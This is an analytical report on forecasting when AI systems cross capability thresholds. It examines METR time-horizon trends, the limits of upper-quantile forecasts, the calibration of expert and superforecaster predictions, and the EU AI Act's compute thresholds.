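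Someone who needed six months to prepare and trusted the 7-month trend would have started in June 2026, four months after the crossing. Using the 4-month trend, they would have started in September 2025 and had five of the six months they needed.

### Would an upper quantile have caught it?

The 7-month trend gives only a median date, so it is fairer to test whether a 90% line drawn in March 2025 would have covered the faster 4-month trend. Suppose a forecaster had extended the 7-month trend and assumed a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings around it, a factor of about 1.5. For March 2026, the median would have been 3.3 hours and the 90% line 5.6 hours. The 4-month trend reaches 8 hours by then, which is above the 90% line and at about the 98% quantile of this forecast.

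METR's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time is 162 to 223 days. Including this uncertainty about the slope raises the 90% line only to about 5.8 hours. To reach 8 hours by March 2026, the line would have needed a standard deviation of a full doubling. METR described the original trend as smooth, so the past scatter gave little reason to draw such a wide band.

Malo and colleagues ran a similar check on real data. They fitted a trend to record-setting models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, with a median ratio of actual to predicted horizon of 3.6. A 90% line would have had to be 3.6 times as high as the trend for even half of these models to fall below it. But a single change in slope produced all eight misses, so they amount to one miss and can't establish how often such a line fails.

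Choosing a different curve by its fit to past data would not have helped in March 2025. At the time, METR compared exponential growth with linear and hyperbolic growth and found that the exponential fitted much better. The accelerating curves fitted about as well only after the data included the acceleration.

But METR's original report had already mentioned that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months, an estimate based on six models. A forecaster could have given this faster trend some probability and mixed the forecasts from the two trends. The next table shows the date by which such a mixture gives a 10% chance of reaching 8 hours, assuming the same scatter around both trends.

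| Probability given to the 4-month trend | Date of a 10% chance of 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 0% | early July 2026 |
| 5% | late May 2026 |
| 10% | late April 2026 |
| 20% | early March 2026 |
| 50% | mid-January 2026 |

The forecaster would have needed to give the faster trend a probability of about 30% to put the 10% date as early as the actual crossing. One early crossing doesn't prove a 10% date wrong. The more important result is that the date moves by nearly six months across the table as the probability in the first column changes. A regression on six models can't determine which row is right, so the warning date depended mostly on a judgement about whether the trend had broken.

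### A direct forecast from yearly gains

Direct forecasting seems to avoid that judgement, because it takes the spread of yearly outcomes straight from past years. The illustrative calculation below uses the best model in METR's January table as of 15 March each year, adds Opus 4.6 for 2026, and measures each year's gain in doublings.

| Year ending 15 March | Record at start | Record at end | Gain in doublings |
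|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 0.04 |
| 2025 | 3.6 minutes | 60 minutes | 4.06 |
| 2026 | 60 minutes | about 12 hours | 3.58 |

To forecast March 2027, the forecaster applies each past gain to the latest record of 12 hours. The results are about 12, 144 and 200 hours, so the median forecast is about 144 hours. It is far above the lowest because the data show hardly any progress in the first year and a great deal in the second.

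The same method would have missed the 8-hour crossing. In March 2025, a forecaster using these models had two yearly gains to work from, 0.65 and 2.72 doublings on the old task suite. Applying the larger gain to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon on that suite gives 6.2 hours for March 2026, about half of what METR later measured. On the new suite, the gain between the same two models is 4.06 doublings instead of 2.72. So the largest past gain, which matters most for an upper quantile, depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

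### The highest quantile that n gains can support

Three past gains can't provide a 90% quantile. Suppose that the n past gains and next year's gain are independent draws from one distribution. Each of the n + 1 gains is then equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that next year's gain exceeds every past one is

1 / (n + 1).

A forecast that uses the largest of n past gains is therefore the n/(n + 1) quantile, and the data support no higher quantile. With three gains, the limit is 75%. In the example, the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for March 2027 are 12, 144 and 200 hours.

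| Quantile wanted | Separate past gains needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 98% | 49 |
| 99% | 99 |

METR's series began with models from 2019, so by March 2026 it contained seven separate yearly gains. These support at most an 87.5% quantile, short of 90%. Using all seven also assumes that gains before and after the arrival of reasoning models come from the same distribution, which Epoch AI's tests contradict. Reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, and the two full years since then support only a 67% quantile. If growth is still speeding up, even these limits are too high, because next year's gain is then more likely than any earlier one to be the largest.

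Calculating the twelve-month gain every month adds data points, but they still come from only three separate years. The 37 monthly values from March 2023 to March 2026 give 25 overlapping gains. If a forecaster fits a 95% quantile line to these gains, only 5% of them, or 1.25 points, should lie above it. Because the fit estimates a slope and an intercept, the line normally passes through two points and leaves at most one above it, so the heights of two or three points determine the whole line. Since the windows overlap, those points probably all reflect the jump from a few minutes to an hour.

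Three years contain twelve separate quarterly gains, enough to estimate a 92% quantile, but only for a forecast three months ahead. To extend the forecast to a year, the forecaster has to assume how one quarter's surprise carries over to the next, an assumption that direct forecasting was meant to avoid.

The other way past the limit is to assume a shape for the tail. If yearly gains follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the three observed gains, the 90% quantile for March 2027 is about 500 hours. That calculation treats the standard deviation as known, but three gains barely determine it. Using a t-distribution to account for this raises the quantile to about 1,900 hours, close to a working year. Both estimates use the same data, and neither is very reliable.

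### What forecasters have published instead

No published forecast of METR's series appears to use direct quantile regression. The nearest equivalents either resample a fitted trend or rely on judgement, as Cotra's quantiles for the end of 2026 do.

Malo and colleagues resampled the record-setting models 10,000 times, fitted a straight line each time and extended it to several thresholds. With models from 2023 onwards, their central estimate for when the record reaches 167 hours, a working month, is around September 2027, and the middle 90% of the resampled dates run from April 2027 to February 2028. Including models from 2019 onwards moves the central estimate 14 months later, to November 2028, well outside that range.

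This kind of interval shows how much the fitted line would change with a different sample of models. It isn't a 90% interval for the crossing date, because it omits the scatter of future records around the line and any future change in slope. Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation and don't present them as a forecast.

The slope may already be changing again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Slower growth in computing power could slow progress.

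Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 2.6 doublings short of a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, the record reaches a working month in early September 2027. If public horizons started to double twice as fast, it would do so in April 2027, and someone who needed six months to prepare would already be late.

### Uncertainty in today's horizon

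All these forecasts start from the latest record, which METR can measure only roughly. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may not have crossed the 8-hour threshold. The interval does rule out the slow branch, because the 7-month trend predicted about 3 hours for February 2026.

Cotra gives two reasons for the width. The suite has few very long tasks, whose human times are more often guesses, and the best models could already do most of the suite. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Malo and colleagues followed METR's rule and left models above that limit out of their fit. METR's series had no new models between the warning and the November update, so a warning system based on it would have had no new readings for half a year while the record passed through the range of interest.

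The series would be incomplete even with a perfect task suite. METR says it has limited capacity and skips some notable releases, and that a measurement typically takes at least one or two weeks. It also had to correct a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026.

Errors in the human times affect every model at once. In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler re-estimated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in those times (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. This section converts the sizes of several errors into months of progress, assuming four months per doubling.

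| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 15 months from end to end |
| Systematic error in human times, as large as the differences between people | 2.3 times higher or lower | 5 months either way |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 1.4 to 2.2 months |
| New task suite, effect on GPT-5 | 55% higher | 2.5 months |

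An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler's result is therefore reassuring about growth rates but not about crossing dates, which also depend on the line's height. The analysis also could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to short ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

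METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned this assumption and replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible curve, which better predicted success on tasks held back from the fit. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

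The acceleration in METR's series seems to reflect a real acceleration in ability on these tasks. When the same researchers estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and then rescaled the estimates, these almost matched METR's published horizons. This is evidence against the possibility that the huge gain in the year to March 2025 was partly an illusion, caused by the record passing through the flat range that year.

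The flat range is a bigger worry for higher thresholds. Nguyen and Fithian could estimate the curve only up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their suite. If the curve has another flat stretch beyond that, a small improvement in ability could raise the record by several doublings at once. An upper quantile based on past gains would then be too low, whereas it would be too high if the curve were steep there.

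Joining results from different suites is risky for similar reasons. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on one suite in February 2026, and the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on another in November. Treated as one series, these figures imply that time horizons doubled about every eight months, less than half as fast as METR reports. A forecaster who did this might conclude that progress had slowed sharply, when the apparent slowdown could come from the new tasks or an overestimate for Opus 4.6.

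### Whether horizons reflect real work

Critics also dispute what a crossing would mean. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, those gaps equal 20 or 21 months of growth.

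METR had not measured the models in question, so Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from Epoch AI's capabilities index, and some of the gap may come from that conversion. But METR agrees with much of the criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

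Newer tests support the critics on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

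How much this matters for early warning depends on the threshold. An attempt to break into a computer system either succeeds or fails, so tasks like METR's are a reasonable guide to when models might do it unaided. If the threshold is the ability to replace a research team, models will probably cross it on METR's scale well before they can actually replace one. A warning that comes too early is less dangerous than one that comes too late, but it could trigger a burdensome precaution a year or two before it is needed.

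Naam finds that the gap is growing, so dividing METR's horizons by 33 would not fix the problem. A forecaster could extrapolate the companies' internal figures, but those cover an even shorter period. Naam's comparison of growth rates at OpenAI runs from June to October 2026, less than half the year needed to measure one yearly gain.

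## Benchmark forecasts from 2022 to 2026, scored against outcomes

METR's series offers only one well-documented early crossing. There are more forecasts of other benchmarks and milestones, and enough of them have resolved to allow a rough count. For early warning, how often outcomes exceeded the upper quantiles matters more than whether the median was too low, which is the focus of most reviews. A forecaster's median can be far off even when outcomes rarely exceed the 90th percentile.

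### A regression forecast for early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how AI agents would score on three benchmarks at the start of 2026. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1.

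They first compared six regression methods, each starting from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two methods fit an S-shaped curve from that input straight to the benchmark score. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, z, with a straight line, and then convert it to a score y with a sigmoid σ:

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f).

One such measure, PC-1, is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. The researchers wanted to predict the frontier, so they fitted the straight line only to record-setting models. They fitted the sigmoid to all models.

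For the comparison, they sorted 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. These are the typical errors (root mean square) on record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
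|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Although the method based on release date and Elo ranked second, they used it for the real forecast because almost every leading model has a public Elo rating. Developers seldom disclose training compute, and many models lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. The ranking is fragile because each test group contained few record-setting models. Some test windows lasted only two months, so the errors are also a poor guide to the accuracy of a forecast eleven months ahead.

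The score depends heavily on the software around the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers' simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent known to use that model solved 62%. They therefore made a low forecast for simple agents and a high forecast for the best public agents. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. For RE-Bench, they made only a low forecast, 0.73.

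To express uncertainty, the forecasters refitted the model to 10,000 resampled datasets and recorded when each fit reached a high score. These are the dates for the high forecasts on the first two benchmarks and the low forecast on RE-Bench.

| Threshold | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 |
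| RE-Bench, 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 |

The early end of each interval is the date by which the forecast gave a 2.5% chance of crossing, which is also the date when the 97.5% line reaches the threshold. The late tails are long mainly because the time to a crossing is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. The RE-Bench dates are 6, 22 and 99 months after February 2025. The early date corresponds to progress at about four times the expected speed, and the late date to about a quarter of the expected speed.

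RE-Bench scores passed 1 before the end of 2025, about a year ahead of the central date but inside the interval. Someone who relied on the central date and needed six months to prepare would have started in June 2026, at least five months after the crossing. The SWE-bench Verified record was still about 81% at the end of 2025, so that crossing did not come before its early limit either.

This is a mild success for the early limits, but partly for the wrong reason. The RE-Bench interval was probably so wide because METR had supplied scores for only eight models. The researchers warned that reasoning models might speed up progress beyond their forecasts, but the resampling gave that possibility no separate weight.

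### The same benchmarks in a survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI later analysed the forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the sample was not a cross-section of opinion.

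| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

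The regression and the survey were both 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. If the researchers had treated their backtest error of 9.5 points as a standard deviation, their 90th percentile for Cybench would have been 78%, which the outcome exceeded.

The survey did much better on RE-Bench. Its more bullish respondents argued that reasoning models suited such tasks, an advantage that a trend line fitted mostly to older models could not reflect. The outcome is approximate because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

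Some of the error on Cybench came from respondents' expectations about what developers would report. Many thought developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasting the highest published score requires predicting both what models can do and what developers will report.

Fewer than four in ten respondents gave the optional 80% interval, whose upper end is their 90th percentile. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 70% for Cybench. It was 58% for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion a year against a median forecast of $16 billion.

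On each of the seven questions with intervals (the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern about AI), more than half of the respondents' intervals contained the outcome. The upper ends of those intervals were therefore at or above the outcome, and so was the median respondent's 90th percentile, even though five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. The OSWorld result is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI later raised that outcome from 66.3%.

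Individual respondents did worse than the median respondent. On Cybench, 30% of individual intervals missed the outcome, presumably because it was above them. If so, about three times the intended share of 90th-percentile estimates were too low. On revenue, it was about four times the intended share. A group's median estimate is safer to use than a randomly chosen member's, at least when the members err in different directions.

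The survey also asked about thresholds that a developer acts on. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median estimate for a rise from low to medium was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy. For help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median estimate for a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three ratings rose. Someone who prepared only for events judged more likely than not would have missed the weapons threshold, while someone who would tolerate a 10% risk of being late would have prepared for all three.

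### The 2022 tournament

Earlier forecasters had been much further off. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

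If those figures are the chance of a result at least as good as the one achieved, subtracting each from 100% gives that outcome's percentile in the group's forecast.

| Result | Quantile in the experts' forecast | Quantile in the superforecasters' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79% | 91% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 75% | 93% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 57% | 80% |
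| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 91% | 98% |

Three of the four results were above the superforecasters' 90th percentile, and one was above the experts'. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate across all resolved questions, so good overall accuracy did not guarantee a good upper-quantile forecast for AI.

The same participants expected green technology to improve faster than it did, so general caution doesn't explain their misses on AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and experts' was 0.60 million.

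Individual participants also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The institute attributes this partly to how many of the questions concerned slow-moving variables or unlikely events. The median of all forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it also showed no advantage over extrapolation.

### A panel that usually stops at 75%

The institute now surveys a standing panel (LEAP) almost every month. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Its forecasts of quantities typically give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Outcomes will exceed even a perfectly calibrated 75% quantile one time in four, so it is a low upper bound for someone who wants warning of a dangerous threshold.

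In mid-2025 the experts forecast the best score on FrontierMath for three dates. The table shows the median of the individual experts' quantiles. The 2026 outcome comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| End of | Median | 75% line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

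Scores stayed below the upper forecast for 2025 by less than a percentage point. Models passed the upper forecast for 2027 at least fifteen months early. A normal distribution fitted to the three quantiles for 2027 would put the 90th percentile at a score of about 85%, and models have passed that too.

But the test changed in between. A June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a quarter of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scores 94% now would have scored about 70% on the original version, which is on the 2027 line. So the one-point margin over the 2030 line means very little.

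The median expert on the panel also gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, before the experts' 10% date. If their 10% was spread evenly over the period, they gave about a 5% chance of a solution that early. Todd's estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, which Todd also cites, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

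Some of the LEAP probabilities were low because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many panelists thought this made the early dates almost impossible, whatever the technology could do. The experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least a 20% chance by the end of 2027.

Two more median LEAP forecasts were matched or exceeded within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts forecast a score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems, which gives its score a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecast was still too low,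 but a record on such a small test can jump by luck.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median, and at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 3.5 hours in less than three weeks.

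### Cotra's quantiles and one surprising measurement

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how much one new data point can change an experienced forecaster's mind. Cotra placed third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% quantile of 15 hours and an 80% quantile of about 40 hours.

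She set her median by extending the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and adding a little in case the faster recent trend continued. Prediction market traders had similar expectations. In early February, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* implied a median of about 20 hours and a 90th percentile of about 44.

METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after the previous record-holder. On 5 March Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. She also cited evidence beyond the 12-hour estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would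 take a person many weeks.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is slightly above Cotra's January median, well below the 80% line, at about the 70% quantile of the market's forecast, and barely a quarter of the revised figure.

The January forecast therefore looks better than the revision, but the comparison is uncertain. METR's 27-hour estimate comes from new, harder tasks and covers only public models. Applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for errors in human task times gives a range of 12 to 62 hours, which extends from below Cotra's 20% quantile to above the 80% quantile but stays under 100 hours.

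Growth from 4.8 to 24 hours in thirteen months would pass through about 6.6 hours at the time of Opus 4.6. The February estimate of 12 hours was 0.86 doublings higher. METR's 95% interval for the model, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of about 0.93 doublings, so the gap was smaller than one standard error of the measurement.

Taking the January quantiles at face value and weighting the new estimate by its precision would have raised the median forecast for the end of the year only to about 26 hours, while extending a line through the last two records would have raised it to more than 600 hours. Cotra's revision falls between these and closely matches the growth rate METR later reported. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives about 96 hours at the end of December.

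The gap between 96 and 27 hours must then come mostly from the starting level. Extrapolating back from 27 hours at the same growth rate gives only about 4.5 hours for February. As with the apparent slowdown between METR's suites, the cause could be the Opus 4.6 estimate, the new tasks or both. Extrapolating a year ahead from a single noisy record is unreliable, even when the growth rate is right.

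Reacting to a surprise can still improve forecasts. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual outcome, while the median made afterwards was around 10% above it.

Epoch AI's analysis reacted more strongly, forecasting a score clearly above 50% and describing 75% as reasonable. The outcome was 40.7%. In both this case and Cotra's, a surprise was evidence of faster progress, but the forecaster adjusted too far in response. Two cases are too few to show how large the adjustment should be.

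For early warning, a forecaster can respond to a surprise by giving weight to both the old view and the new one. This can raise the 90th percentile sharply even when the surprise justifies only a small change in the median. Suppose that in March 2026 a forecaster had given 70% weight to the January forecast and 30% to one with the same spread but a median of 100 hours. The combined median would have risen from 24 hours to about 33, and the 90th percentile from about 50 hours to about 130.

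A larger revision cannot be scored yet. Among Lifland and colleagues, the most bullish forecaster had given a 50% chance that AI would replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. In November 2026, they responded to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. All of them now expect the replacement in 2027, although METR's estimate was rough.

### How many outcomes passed the upper lines

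The table lists the forecasts that include an upper quantile or a probability that can serve as one. A dash means the forecasts don't determine the line. The experts' 75% line for MMLU equalled the outcome, so it doesn't count as exceeded.

| Forecasts | Outcomes | Above the 75% line | Above the 90% line | Above the 95% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, experts | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
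| 2025 survey, middle respondent | 7 | – | 0 | – |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| LEAP experts, Millennium Prize | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Manifold, time horizon (provisional) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the tournament, 2 of 13 outcomes were above the experts' 90th-percentile forecasts, and 4 of 13 were above the superforecasters'. With well-calibrated forecasts, an average of 1.3 outcomes would be above the 90th percentile.

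But this count overstates how often the forecasts failed. A forecast for 2030 can be counted now only if the outcome has already passed its 90% line. If the outcome stays below the line, the forecast can't be counted until 2030. The Millennium Prize and Olympiad questions are in the table only because the events came early. Of the other 11 outcomes, none was above the experts' 90% line and two were above the superforecasters', compared with the 1.1 expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

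On questions whose dates have arrived or nearly arrived, outcomes have stayed within experts' upper-quantile estimates about as often as expected. Leaving out the events that happened early makes the count fairer, but a warning system is meant to catch those events. A full count will have to wait for the other questions the same panels answered.

Most of the failures were in mathematics. All but one of the results above a 90% line came from the Olympiad gold, the Millennium Prize and the MATH benchmark, and two of those above a 75% line came from FrontierMath. The 98% line for open-weight models also moved most in mathematics. A wider spread for mathematics than for other subjects would have removed much of the problem, but forecasters would have had to know in advance which subject needed it.

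Cotra's forecasts of specific tasks fit this pattern. In January 2026 she listed five tasks, such as organizing a wedding or making a festival-quality short film, and gave AI about a 20% chance of doing each by the end of the year. If the forecasts were right, AI would do about one of the five. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed them in August and found that AI had arguably done one, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not writing the paper. AI was not close to organizing a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

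### Why misses come in clusters

Four exceedances in 13 would happen only about 3% of the time if the lines were correct and the outcomes independent. The outcomes are far from independent, because the same few models set records on most benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Their own three predictions all depended on one straight line from release date to Elo. If ability grows faster than that line, all three tend to be too low.

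Suppose ten forecasts have correct 90th percentiles, and a shared trend produces 80% of the variance in their errors. The number of outcomes above those percentiles then depends almost entirely on how the trend turns out.

| Shared trend compared with expectations | Chance that each outcome exceeds its 90% line | Expected exceedances out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 0.2% | about 0 |
| One standard deviation faster | 19% | 2 |
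| Two standard deviations faster | 87% | 9 |

Averaged over all possible trends, each line still fails 10% of the time, so the forecasts are calibrated. But in most years no line fails, and occasionally nearly ten fail in the same year. Such lines could produce both the 2025 survey's zero failures in seven and the superforecasters' three in four, so neither result is strong evidence about calibration. Even independent lines would produce zero failures in seven almost half the time.

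Todd describes a shared cause of this kind for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts on several subjects were too low at once. Todd also says he misread scores near the bottom of a scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. That mistake also shifts forecasts for every new and difficult benchmark in the same direction.

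The correlation isn't perfect. In 2025, models fell short of the forecasts on SWE-bench Verified but easily beat them on Cybench. SWE-bench Verified was near its practical maximum, since the models Epoch AI tested had solved only 87% of its problems between them.

When thresholds follow a shared trend, the realistic danger is that most will be crossed early together, when evaluators and security teams are busiest. A regulator who watches ten such thresholds and has a 10% date for each might plan to handle only one early crossing at a time.

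### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters have instead overestimated progress. Cotra did so on every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of the project's members overpredicted SWE-bench Verified and two others overpredicted RE-Bench. These members had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Todd cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

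The scenario may be much less accurate for real work. Naam calculates that the task lengths it implies at 80% success are more than 110 times those recorded inside OpenAI and Google. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk as saying in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not.

Todd nonetheless ranks company leaders among the better forecasters. He suggests that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. But his ranking covers 18 months in which the shared trend was fast. Everyone who predicted fast progress looks good after such a period, whether through insight or luck, and a slower period would have reversed much of the ranking.

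A forecast that is too early as a median can still be useful as an upper quantile. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking that there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a METR time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. By then, GPT-5 had reached a little over two hours. The record passed 8 hours in February 2026, so August 2025 would have been six months too early as a median. But a developer who needed six months to prepare and used August 2025 as the 10% date would have started in February 2025 and finished half a year before the crossing.

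## Compute thresholds in law and the decision to act early

Legislators in the EU and two US states have already set thresholds for training compute, and developers whose models exceed them take on legal duties. Forecasters have to choose their own thresholds for benchmark scores and time horizons. Compute is also a physical quantity that developers buy in advance, so it may be easier to forecast than a test score.

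### The thresholds and their status

The lower threshold is in the EU AI Act's *Article 51*. If training a general-purpose model took a total of more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure, as amended in July 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition.

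The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

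The threshold may change, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In 2025 MLex reported that France and Germany wanted it raised. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

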